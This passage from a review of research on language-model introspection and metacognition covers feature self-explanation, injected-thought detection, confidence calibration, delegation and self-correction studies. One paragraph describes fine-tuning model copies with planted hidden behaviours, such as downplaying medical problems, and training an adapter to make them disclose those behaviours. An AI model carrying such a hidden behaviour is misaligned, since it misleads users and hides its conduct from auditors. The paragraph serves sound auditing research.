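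Li and colleagues tested whether a model explains itself better than another model can. In one test, they trained several models to explain Llama-3.1-8B's features. Both scores in the table are out of 100. The second is the simulator score for whole activation vectors from ordinary text, which the models hadn't been trained on.

| Model giving the explanation | Match with library description | Simulator score |
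|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, its predecessor | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, its post-trained version | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B with a prepared translation | 74.1 | 33.8 |

Li and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access, since Llama-3.1-8B explains its own features better than Qwen or the much larger Llama can. But its predecessor explains them just as well. When they repeated part of the experiment with Gemma-2-9B, the post-trained version explained the original's features better than the original did, by 57.1 to 43.5. Near copies like these have states similar to the original's, but they don't have its private states.

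The advantage over unrelated models probably comes from a shared format. The researchers gave the explaining model each feature as a list of numbers, inserted into the prompt in place of a word. Llama-3.1-8B already uses such lists in its own processing, while Qwen and the 70-billion-parameter Llama had to learn to translate them. When the researchers prepared this translation in advance by matching the two models' activations on ordinary text, the larger Llama's simulator score nearly tripled. When Llama-3.1-8B describes a list inserted into its prompt, it is interpreting an input in a familiar format rather than observing its own activity.

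Sharing a format does save training data. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama reached 71% of its final score for matching library descriptions, while Qwen reached 35% of its final score, which was lower than Llama's.

For the other two kinds of question, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to explain themselves and each other. The figures show how often the whole answer was right:

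| Question | Qwen on Qwen | Llama on Qwen | Llama on Llama | Qwen on Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | 64.0% | 54.1% | 48.6% | 41.7% |
| Input ablation | 83.4% | 58.1% | 63.8% | 56.7% |

Each model explained itself better than the other model explained it, so general skill can't account for the result. Without this training, Qwen got only 5.0% and 8.9% of the answers about itself right.

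Most of the success with patching didn't require the model to understand the patched activations. Qwen still reached 59.9% accuracy when the researchers retrained it in the same way but left those activations out of the question. It may have predicted its own answers from the text, which would be self-simulation. These tests also didn't include a near copy, the comparison that removed the advantage for features. Karvonen and colleagues later found no such advantage in the same two models when they asked about more natural edits to prompts.

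### Training models to report injections

Lindsey suggested that a little training might help models that can't report injected concepts. Fonseca Rivera (2025), in *Training Introspective Behavior*, tried this with DeepSeek-7B. He added a concept vector only at the last token before the reply and trained the model to answer "I detect an injected thought about" followed by the concept. On trials without an injection, the model learned to deny detecting anything. He used 40 concepts, four injection strengths and five versions of the question.

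Before training, the model detected and named the injected concept in one of 240 trials, and it falsely reported an injection in four of 60 trials without one. After training, when tested on 20 new concepts, including "origami" and "volcano", it reported an injection in 19 of 20 trials at every strength. It also named the concept in 17 trials at the lowest strength, but in only 11 at the highest, often because it got stuck repeating "I detect". It made no false reports in 60 trials without an injection.

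The injection ended before the model began to write, so the vector couldn't directly affect every word as it did in Lindsey's experiment. But its effects remained in the activations at that token, and the model could draw on them throughout the reply. Fonseca Rivera had made the vectors from activations at the same point in the prompt "Tell me about [concept]", where they prepare the model to write about the concept. So a model that had learned to write "I detect an injected thought about" whenever its activations were unusual might complete the sentence with whatever topic those activations made most likely.

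Like Lindsey's, this design can't show whether a model recognises injections or just unusual states. Many of the 60 trials without an injection may have been nearly identical, because they didn't involve any concept. Fonseca Rivera doesn't claim to have shown metacognition, and says the model may be matching patterns in its activations.

*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* similarly trains small Llama models to say which of ten sentences received an injection. Before training, the 1-billion-parameter model was right 9.6% of the time, about the same as guessing. After training, its accuracy on new concepts averaged 60.6% across a range of layers and injection strengths. The 3-billion-parameter model improved from 14.4% to 34.7%, and the 8-billion-parameter model from 16.8% to 28.3%.

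Accuracy depended heavily on what the models trained on. Training the smallest model with injections always at the same layer raised its accuracy only to 28.2%, and training it on random noise instead of concepts gave 14.9%. If training had brought out a general ability to detect altered activations, noise should have worked better than that.

The paper's evidence for a general skill comes from a different task, in which the model has to say which of two sentences received the stronger injection. Training on location raised the smallest model's average accuracy on this task from 30.2% to as much as 52.2%, but guessing would give 50%. At the best combination of layer and strengths, its accuracy rose from 49.9% to 100%, so some of the skill may have transferred. For the average to be so much lower, though, the model must tend to pick the weaker injection at some other settings. The 3-billion-parameter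 model never averaged above 45%, however it was trained, and the 8-billion-parameter model reached 52.6% at best.

### A general ability or a narrow detector

Singh and colleagues exclude fine-tuned models from their tests because fine-tuning may give a model a mechanism for one task instead of revealing an ability it already had. High scores alone don't show which happened. Ferrara's fine-tuned Qwen, for example, reported every intervention in its test, while the original model reported none.

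In all of these experiments, the trained models performed well on new examples, which is some evidence against memorisation. But a narrow detector can also handle new examples of the same kind. A general ability should carry over to other kinds of self-report, and there is little evidence of that. Plunkett and colleagues tested new decisions but always asked for weights on five attributes, and they say they don't know whether the benefit extends to other internal processes. Adding a trained bias vector to Gemma improved its reports of injections but not its self-knowledge in general.

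*Introspection Adapters*, by Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, gives the most promising sign that this kind of training generalises. They fine-tuned many copies of one model to give each a different behaviour, such as downplaying medical problems. They then trained a single adapter, a small set of extra weights, to make the copies describe their own planted behaviours. Anthropic reports that the adapter also worked on models whose behaviours and fine-tuning methods were very different from those used to train it. It worked better with larger models and more varied training data.

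Still, much of the ability to describe planted behaviours may come from the adapter. The result shows that the model contains information about a planted behaviour in a form that a small addition can put into words, which would be useful for auditing even if the model could never have described the behaviour unaided. A more direct test of a general ability would be to train a model to report its weights and then test whether it detects injections, or the reverse.

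### Does the report depend on what it describes?

Morris and Plunkett call it causal bypassing when an intervention causes an accurate report, but not by way of the state the report describes. Betley and colleagues' models might be an example, if training caused the risk-taking and the self-description separately.

A similar problem arises when two internal signals rise and fall together. Suppose a model learns to report how strongly its activations represent the law, and all the legal texts in its training are also formal. It could report how strongly they represent formality instead and nearly always be right. To find out which signal it uses, a researcher would have to raise one without the other. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026), by Tang and colleagues, addresses this problem. According to Rubin and colleagues' summary, the paper finds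 that accurate self-reports can rely on correlated information instead of the signal they are supposed to describe, and that training on interventions reduces this reliance.

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked for this dependence inside models. They repeated the character experiment on open Qwen3 models, training adapters only on choices. Models of every size learned to choose well, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, showed signs of learning to report the new preferences, and only late in training. After 1,000 training steps, a tuned version's choices correlated 0.82 with the hidden weights, but its reports correlated only 0.25 with the weights it was using. After 3,000 steps, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83.

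Because of the delay, the researchers had two versions of one model that both chose well, but only the later one could explain its choices. When they removed the adapter layer by layer, the later version's performance changed five or six layers earlier in the model than the other version's. They suggest that training had moved the preferences to where the model's existing mechanisms for putting things into words could access them.

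To test this, they trained only the early layers of the 14-billion-parameter model, which hadn't learned to report its preferences when they trained all 40 layers. With only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers trained, its reports became much more accurate. This is good evidence that where a preference is stored affects whether a model can report it. It also shows that a model can learn to act on a preference without learning to describe it accurately, contrary to what the simplest version of the bypass explanation might suggest.

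Atkinson and colleagues then asked whether they could recognise an accurate reporter without checking its reports. They trained 32 pairs of small adapters, each pair for one new character, on top of the earlier and later versions. For each adapter, they estimated how much each part contributed to choosing and to reporting, and compared the two patterns by cosine similarity. The similarity averaged 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. Reporting relied most on layer 38 in both groups. Choosing also relied most on layer 38 in the accurate reporters, but on layer 49 in the inaccurate ones.

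These scores are estimates, so the researchers checked them by switching on only the parts of the adapter that mattered most for one task and testing it on the other. Accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the full adapter's effect. Guo and colleagues had found a similar overlap between answers and reports by copying activations.

Shared structure makes it much less likely that the report and the choice agree by coincidence, but it doesn't show that the model observes itself choosing. The model might use the same stored preferences for both tasks, as a shopper might use one list to buy groceries and to tell a friend what she needs. The report and the decision would then have the same cause, but the report wouldn't depend on the process of deciding.

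Some other effect of longer training could also have raised the similarity, because all the accurate reporters in the 32 pairs were built on the later version and all the inaccurate ones on the earlier version. The scores varied widely among the accurate reporters, with a standard deviation of 0.26, and the two groups overlapped, so a score of 0.1 could easily come from either. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate reporter with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", whose account of its preferences is true but isn't based on them.

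## Knowing what one knows and can do

If a model can identify which of its answers are likely to be wrong, people can decide whether to rely on an answer without knowing how the model reached it. The model could also use this ability to decide when to say "I don't know", ask for help or turn down a task. None of this requires introspection. Introspection would matter only where a model predicts its own success better than an outside observer could from the same question and answer.

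### When to answer

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence agrees with how often it is right. To measure miscalibration, researchers usually sort answers by confidence, divide them into N groups of equal size, and average the gaps between confidence and results:

calibration error = (1/N) Σ |xᵢ − yᵢ|

Here xᵢ is the average confidence in group i and yᵢ is the share of its answers that are right. If a model is 90% confident in one group of answers but right on 70% of them, and 60% confident in another but right on 50%, the error is 15 percentage points.

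AUROC measures how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, which calibration doesn't show. Both matter when a wrong answer is worse than no answer. Suppose a right answer scores +1, a wrong one −3 and an abstention 0. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is p − 3(1 − p), or 4p − 3. This is positive only if p is above 75%, so the model should answer above that level and abstain below it.

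Suppose there are 50 easy questions, each with a 90% chance of a right answer, and 50 hard ones, each with a 60% chance. Answering only the easy ones earns 30 points on average, and answering all of them earns nothing. A model that reports 75% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but it can't pick out the easy questions. Whatever its threshold, it answers all the questions or none, and earns nothing on average either way. Another model reports 95% on the easy questions and 80% on the hard ones. It is overconfident and answers everything, so it also earns nothing on average. But a developer who has seen its past results can raise its threshold to 90%, so that it answers only the easy questions and earns 30 points.

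### From "is this true?" to "do I know?"

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly et al., 2022) studied Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters, nearly all without post-training. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the probabilities the largest model gave to the letters closely matched how often those answers were correct. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made accuracy and calibration worse.

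They then had the models judge their own answers. A model answered a question, was shown its answer as a proposed answer, and chose between "True" and "False". The probability it gave to "True" is called P(True). Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually close to 50% whatever the answer, but with 20 examples it was reasonably well calibrated. Showing the model five of its own attempts at a short question also helped, since a right answer tends to turn up repeatedly, though another model could have used the same repetition to judge the answer.

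The researchers also trained models to predict, before answering, the probability that they would know the answer, called P(IK) for "I know". They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question, so a model that got 20 right had a target of about 67%. On new trivia questions, the largest model's P(IK) had an AUROC of 0.864. Without further training, it reached 0.928 on arithmetic, but only 0.687 on writing Python functions and 0.606 on completing passages from stories. P(IK) also changed with information in the prompt. When the model was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, P(IK) was 18%, but it rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article about Idaho's hall of fame.

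A model trained this way might learn only how hard questions are in general. To check, Kadavath and colleagues trained two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with the same architecture but different pretraining data. On questions that only A answered correctly, the average P(IK) was 0.463 for A and 0.409 for B. On questions that only B answered correctly, it was 0.408 for A and 0.477 for B. They also trained each model to predict the other's knowledge. B predicted B's knowledge better than A did, with an AUROC of 0.872 against 0.846, but the two models predicted A's knowledge equally well. So P(IK) contained a little information specific to each model, and much more about how difficult the questions were.

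### What has changed since 2022

Post-training has made a model's probabilities a less reliable guide to whether its answers are right. Kadavath and colleagues found that their post-trained models were badly overconfident, but that sampling at a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this. With two options, that temperature turns a probability of 98% into 83%. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which proposes rewarding models for useful confidence, reports the more serious problem that common methods of post-training and inference can make the probability of an answer a much worse predictor of whether it is right. Changing the temperature can't fix this, because it mostly preserves the order in which a model ranks its answers.

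A model can even be worse at judging an answer when the answer is its own. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models were consistently more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when it appeared as the user's. For one group of wrong answers, confidence was close to 0 when they were attributed to the user and as high as 60% when they were attributed to the model. Attributing the answer to someone else may be the easiest way to get a better judgement.

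Training a model to state its confidence helps, but what that confidence reflects depends on the questions. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict their accuracy on factual multiple-choice questions before answering them. The models' confidence followed their accuracy on questions similar to the training data, but in other subjects it followed their consistency, or how strongly they favoured a single answer. A model that would name the same wrong city every time would then be confident in a wrong answer. This may also explain why P(IK) carried over only partly to new tasks. Consistency is at least a fact about the model that an observer can't infer from the question alone, but anyone who can ask the model the question ten times can estimate it.

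Newer models' confidence can still be almost unrelated to whether they are right. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models tried to identify a teenager's writing. The correlation between confidence and correctness was only 0.119 for Claude Fable 5, and negative for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o, which were more confident when wrong. This is one narrow and unusual task, and some models barely varied their confidence. DeepSeek V4's confidence averaged 88 out of 100 with a standard deviation of 5.2, which leaves little room for any correlation.

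### Choices instead of statements

A model's statements of confidence may imitate the way people hedge. Animals can't state their confidence, so researchers let them skip trials and check whether they skip the ones they would get wrong. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) adapts this method into two games.

In the Delegate Game, a model sees how a teammate did on earlier questions, then either answers each new question itself or passes it to the teammate. The goal is to get as many right answers for the team as possible, so the model should answer when it is more likely than the teammate to be right. Ackerman used 447 science questions and 500 factual ones, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer version, and had already tested the models on them without a teammate.

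A model might delegate whenever a question looks hard, so Ackerman adjusted for the question's topic, its length, how many of its characters weren't letters and, for the science questions, how difficult people had rated it. Where token probabilities were available, he also adjusted for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. After these adjustments, many models still delegated more often on questions they had already got wrong. The effect was weak, with a correlation of at most 0.3, and few models showed it on all four sets of questions. Newer models generally did better.

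Getting a question wrong is a crude sign of uncertainty, since a model can be confidently mistaken. Ackerman also used the entropy of the model's original answer probabilities, which is higher when the probabilities are spread more evenly. Entropy predicted delegation better than wrong answers did, with a correlation of nearly 0.5 in the best model.

The models made poor use of whatever they knew. Nearly 30% of the surface features that predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction. Several models, for instance, delegated questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. OpenAI's models nearly always answered too many questions themselves. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 made its team more accurate than the better player alone, by 5.4 percentage points on the multiple-choice science questions and 8.6 on the short factual ones.

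Ackerman mostly adjusts for what makes a question look hard to people. Some questions are hard for language models in particular, and another model's uncertainty would measure that better. If GPT-4o's entropy predicted Grok 3's delegation as well as Grok's own entropy did, we wouldn't need to suppose that Grok was using a private signal. Ackerman's main analysis doesn't include this comparison.

In the Second Chance Game, a model sees a question it has answered before, but not its answer. It is told, truthfully or not, that the answer was wrong and that it must choose a different one. To succeed, it has to work out what it said the first time. Some answers change whenever the prompt does, so Ackerman also ran a version in which the model is told that its first response was "lost in transmission". If a model changes 20% of its answers in that version and 50% when told they were wrong, the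 increase is 30 of a possible 80 percentage points, which gives a score of 0.375.

Even the best models changed their answers only about half as much as they should have. Random guessing, picking an implausible option or adding noise couldn't explain the changes made by GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini. On both multiple-choice sets, these models tended to switch to what had originally been their second choice. That fits self-simulation, in which the model works out its usual answer and avoids it. But any capable model, told that an earlier answer was wrong, could suspect that the obvious answer is a trap and avoid it without knowing what it had said before. Asking one model to avoid another's answer would help separate these explanations.

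### Predicting success at a task

Ideally, a model could predict whether it can finish a long task before starting it. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python problems before trying it. They turned off hidden reasoning so that reasoning models couldn't solve the problem first and then report on the result. Every model was overconfident, but most did better than chance at distinguishing problems they would solve from ones they wouldn't. More capable models weren't generally better at this, except in the Claude family.

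They then offered the models contracts that paid $1 for success and charged $1 for failure, so a contract was worth accepting if the chance of success was above 50%. Each model saw nine contracts in a row, chosen so that it could fulfil half of them, and kept a record of its earlier results. A model that accepted every contract would earn nothing on average, while one with perfect foresight would earn 50 cents per contract.

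Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and roughly broke even. Sonnet earned more because it was more selective, not because it had become better at telling which problems it could solve. For example, if a model can fulfil 50 of 100 contracts, and 32 of those are among the 50 it rates most likely to succeed, then accepting only its 50 top-rated contracts earns $14. Barkan and colleagues found that the models' decisions were roughly rational given their stated chances of success, so their losses came mainly from estimates that were too high.

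In a third experiment, ten models tried to fix bugs in real software and gave a new estimate of their chance of success after every use of a tool. Only four were significantly better at predicting success after submitting their work than after the first step. Reasoning models did no better than the others. All the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Sonnet quickly gained confidence on tasks it went on to solve, which at first improved its ability to separate successes from failures. But it also slowly gained confidence on the tasks it was failing, and this ability eventually fell below its starting level.

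An observer who read the same problem, or saw the same failed tests, might predict the outcome as well as the model doing the work, but the main results don't test this. The observer might even do better on the long tasks, if working on a problem is what makes Sonnet overconfident about solving it.

### Knowing which period one's knowledge covers

Financial researchers often test whether a model can forecast prices by asking it to "predict" past ones. The test is meaningless if the model learned the outcomes in training, so some researchers rely on the model to report what it already knows. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested this approach with 2,226 American economic facts from 1999 to 2026, including inflation figures, share prices and interest-rate decisions. In one task, the model had to choose the right value from a list. In another, it had to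 choose a value together with either "I know this value" or "I do not know this value".

| Model | Right answers | Claims to know | Right when it claims to know | Right when it denies knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 71% | 38% | 31% |

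Guessing would be right about 27% of the time. The first column covers only 1,340 of the facts, because the researchers left out figures that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value. The second column covers all the facts, so the two columns aren't strictly comparable.

GPT-5 was right far more often when it claimed to know, so its claims do carry information. Some of that difference comes from recent facts that it had no chance to learn, and comparing only facts from the same period reduces the gap from 34 percentage points to 18. Its denials are weaker evidence of poor self-knowledge than they appear, because someone who is 61% sure of a figure can honestly say that she doesn't know it. GPT-5 seems to apply a strict standard for "know", and Qwen a very loose one. For a financial test, though, the strict standard is the problem, because discarding what GPT-5 claimed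 to know from the period its knowledge covered would leave questions that it still answered correctly 75% of the time, compared with 33% for later periods.

Telling GPT-5 to answer as if it were an earlier date changed what it said about its knowledge but didn't stop it from using that knowledge. Its claims of prior knowledge fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy only fell from 76% to 75%.

Models can also be wrong about when their knowledge ends. Llama's accuracy fell to chance on facts from after mid-2021, but it claimed to know facts from as late as early 2023. Meta's published cutoff, December 2023, is even later. GPT-5's accurate answers and its claims of knowledge both ended in the same quarter as OpenAI's published cutoff, so anyone who looked up the cutoff could have dated the end of its knowledge as well as the model did. The measured dates depend on where the researchers set their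 thresholds, especially for GPT-4o. Qian and colleagues didn't test whether another model could predict which individual facts GPT-5 would get right.

### Models that don't know which model they are

The newest models also have a poor idea of what they are. *LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, 5 December 2026), a set of quick experiments, asked recent Claude and OpenAI models to identify themselves without the system prompt that normally tells them which model they are. They knew their family but not their version or tier, such as Haiku or Opus. Recent models also generally underestimated their own scores on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models, gave itself about the same score as the smaller Haiku 5.5.

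Variengien then let models search the web and write code to test their own abilities, but they barely changed their estimates. When they did, it was mostly because they discovered how recent their knowledge was and concluded that they must be a later model. Variengien suggests that models base their view of themselves on what their pretraining text says about older AI systems, and retain little from the many hard tasks they solve during later training.

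This seems to contradict Barkan and colleagues, whose models overestimated their abilities. But a model can have an outdated estimate of its general ability and still expect to solve a particular problem. Barkan and colleagues' newest models were also a year older. A useful comparison would be to give another model the results of Fable's self-tests and see whether it estimated Fable's score more accurately than Fable did.

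### Comparing models with outside observers

Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, made the comparison directly with 20 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model said yes or no when asked whether it could answer questions from six benchmarks, which ranged from general knowledge to scientific programming. The researchers then looked at questions where one model said yes and another said no. If Claude says it can answer a question and Gemini says it can't, Claude should do better on that question.

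The more confident model rarely had a larger advantage than its better overall performance would predict. On factual questions, the models mostly agreed on which questions were hard, but differed in how hard a question had to be before they said they couldn't answer it. Claude's confidence predicted Gemini's performance about as well as it predicted Claude's. Mathematics seemed to be an exception, but only because reasoning models tried to solve the problem before saying whether they could, which is reliable but saves no work.

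A model's yes or no answer may hide differences in its confidence. Ferrara's Qwen model, for example, gave the same answer whether or not its activations had changed, but was less confident when they had. Moran and Whiting also found information in the models' written reasoning that their yes or no answers didn't use. On three of the six benchmarks, a simple classifier that saw only surface features of a model's reasoning about its confidence did at least as well as the model's own yes or no.

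Other comparisons support the same conclusion. Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama3-70B's correctness better than Llama did, perhaps because it knew more of the answers. *Generalized Correctness Models* repeated the test without showing either model the answer, and again found little sign of private knowledge. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) claims a small amount of "genuine" introspective access, because models were slightly more confident about obscure subjects when they knew the particular fact. The correlation was 0.134, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. Some obscure facts are also better known than others, so whether another model knew the fact might have predicted confidence just as well.

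The best evidence of private knowledge comes from activations. *Masked by Consensus* tested whether probes on a model's own activations predict which of its answers will be right better than probes on another model's activations. Over all questions, they had no consistent advantage. But private knowledge can be hidden when models get the same questions right and wrong, as pairs of the three main models did on about 80% of factual questions on average. On the remaining factual questions, probes on a model's own activations did about 5% better for every model and dataset. This advantage grew from the early and middle layers onwards, as expected if the model were retrieving a memory. There was no advantage in mathematics. Although probes found this signal in factual questions, the models may not be able to use it themselves.

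How much that matters depends on the decision. A model deciding whether to answer can do well with a general sense of difficulty, and an outside observer that needs little compute could make the choice for it. But a sense of difficulty that all models share is useless to a developer who wants to send each question to whichever of several models is most likely to get it right. Some systems already choose between models by their stated confidence, and Moran and Whiting's results suggest that they gain little from it.

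## Finding and correcting one's own mistakes

A model that doubts an answer can try again, but it may replace a right answer with a wrong one. Suppose a model answers a share a of questions correctly at first. On review, it spoils a share b of its right answers and repairs a share c of its wrong ones. Its accuracy is then:

a(1 − b) + (1 − a)c

With a = 0.80, b = 0.10 and c = 0.30, this comes to 0.72 + 0.06 = 0.78. The review costs two percentage points, although the model repairs wrong answers at three times the rate at which it spoils right ones. Review helps only if the repairs outnumber the losses:

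(1 − a)c > ab, or c/b > a/(1 − a)

If a model is 80% accurate, reviewing its answers raises its accuracy only if the share of wrong answers it corrects (c) is more than four times the share of right answers it makes wrong (b). At 95% accuracy, c has to be more than 19 times b, so a more accurate model has to be better at telling its wrong answers from its right ones.

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) measured how often open models corrected wrong answers and made right ones wrong when revising. On yes-or-no reading questions, Llama-3.1-70B corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers and made only 5.4% of its right ones wrong. Its accuracy still fell by 1.1 percentage points, because 89% of its first answers were right. On school maths problems, the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B also corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers, but made 19.1% of its right ones wrong. Its accuracy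 rose by 25.5 points, because only 17% of its first answers were right. Always accepting the revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on the reading questions, 10 of 28 on the maths problems and 9 of 26 on a test of causal inference.

A model could do better by revising only its doubtful answers. Zhang trained classifiers to identify such answers from features of the first answer, such as the model's confidence. On the reading questions, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 80.8% to 72.3% when it revised everything, but rose to 86.0% when a classifier chose which answers to revise. On causal inference, Qwen3-Coder's accuracy was only 56.1% with another classifier choosing, compared with 83.7% when it revised everything. Zhang treats these results as exploratory.

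### From prompting to training

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, studied what they call intrinsic self-correction, in which a model revises its answer without outside feedback. The models struggled to correct their reasoning, and sometimes did worse after trying. Kamoi and colleagues surveyed the field in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) and found no earlier work in which prompting a model to criticise its own answers had succeeded on general tasks. Self-correction did work with reliable external feedback (such as the result of running a program), after large-scale fine-tuning, and on some unusually suitable tasks. Sudoku is probably one of these, since checking a completed grid is far easier than solving the puzzle.

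Kumar and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, to train a model to improve on its first answer. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), they report that the model's second answers to a set of competition maths problems were 4.4 points more accurate than its first, which they call the first significant gain from intrinsic self-correction. The trained model corrected 14.5% of its wrong answers, compared with 9.5% for the original model, and changed far fewer right answers to wrong ones.

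Reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, do much of their checking unprompted. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, searched models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check". Such phrases appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of those from DeepSeek's reasoning models, but in only 1–2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

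A model can write "let me check" without actually checking. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that over 90% of the reflections in eight reasoning models left the current answer unchanged, whether it was right or wrong, and that the models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1's checks after its first answer fixed only five failed answers, all by correcting the formatting. But these counts start after the model has produced a complete answer, so they miss any mistakes it corrected before that.

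### The self-correction blind spot

A model may leave a mistake alone because it can't recognise it, or because it never looks. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these possibilities by putting the same error in two places. In one condition, the user's message contains a question and a wrong answer, such as "1 + 1" and "3", and the model replies. In the other, the model's own reply begins with the wrong answer, and the model continues from there. Tsui defines the blind spot as:

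1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

On school maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B reached the right answer 65.2% of the time when the error was the user's and 1.9% of the time when the error was in its own reply. This relative drop, called the blind spot, was 97%. Over three sets of problems, the blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training, and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

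Adding the single word "Wait" after the error in the model's reply removed most of the difference. The figures show how often the 14 models reached the right answer:

| Type of error | In the user's message | In the model's reply | In the model's reply, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer to a trivial question | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| Mistake inserted into a school maths solution | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
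| Mistake from a real model's maths solution | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

"But" and "However" also helped, though less. Tsui traces the blind spot to training examples. The typical example in ordinary fine-tuning data contains no words like "wait" or "hold on", while the typical examples in two large collections written by reasoning models contain 30 and 170. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of these collections shrank its blind spot by 76.0%. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot.

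The two conditions differ in more than who seems to have made the error. A user's message calls for a response, whereas a reply that already contains an answer looks finished, so the model can stop. Adding "Wait" keeps the model from stopping there. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate authorship from position in the conversation, but found a direction in the activations that distinguishes the two conditions. Shifting Llama-3.1-8B's activations along this direction, towards the condition in which the error is the user's, raised its accuracy on the school maths problems from 1.9% to 25.8%. "Wait" hardly moved the activations in that direction, so it must work in some other way.

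The planted errors also make the blind spot look more important than it is. When Tsui took mistakes that models had made and failed to notice, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may lack the knowledge to catch some of the rest, however they are presented.

The blind spot isn't a failure of introspection either, since the error is visible both times. If anything, access to its own states should make a planted error easier for a model to catch, because the error doesn't match what the model would have written. Claude usually disowned a planted word when Lindsey asked about it, but Tsui didn't ask the models about the planted errors.

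### Signals of a wrong answer

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, tested whether the activations of six open reasoning models show if an answer is correct. They split each model's reasoning at words like "wait" and "alternatively" into chunks that each ended in an intermediate answer, and had Gemini 2.0 Flash mark the answers right or wrong. They then trained small probes to predict the marks from the activations at the end of each chunk.

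For a version of Llama 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the probes' AUROC was 0.84 on competition maths and 0.67 on logic puzzles. Their scores were also well calibrated on the kind of problem they had trained on, but they transferred unevenly to other problems. The competition-maths probe did as well on school maths as a probe trained on school maths. On harder competition problems, though, its calibration error was 0.28, compared with 0.10 for a probe trained on those.

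Zhang and colleagues then used the probe to decide when the model should stop. Once an intermediate answer scored above 0.9, they cut off the reasoning and took that answer. Accuracy stayed at 88.6% and the model produced 19% fewer tokens. A threshold of 0.85 reduced tokens by 24%, with accuracy at 88.2%. Stopping after a fixed number of intermediate answers gave about 82.5% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for the probe at the same length. The researchers conclude that the models encode whether they are right but don't make full use of this information.

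*Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports a larger reduction on general-knowledge questions, where stopping at 95% confidence used 68% fewer tokens and kept 97% of the original performance. However, cutting reasoning short without losing accuracy doesn't prove that a probe detects correctness. The predictor in *DyCon* (2026) also saved many tokens, but it had often learned to spot phrases such as "Final answer". The method in *Prune to Probe* (2026) stops reasoning when the model's decision is stable under small changes to its activations. The paper warns against treating this stability as verification, since a stable answer can be wrong.

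A probe may also be detecting how hard the question is. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested this using activations from early in the reasoning, before the model had committed to an answer. Across different questions, the activations added little to a prediction based on difficulty, the length of the solution and the model's confidence in its words. But the activations could still separate a right attempt from a wrong one at the same question, which difficulty can't explain. Another model might also be able to tell the two attempts apart by reading them.

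In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) looked at whether a model acts on such a signal. They had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions, judge each answer, and then answer again. Accuracy rose 3.7 points, from 75.5% to 79.2%. By the formula above, Gemma must have corrected at least 15% of its wrong answers (3.7/24.5). It was cautious about rejecting answers, approving 98% of its right ones but also 68% of its wrong ones.

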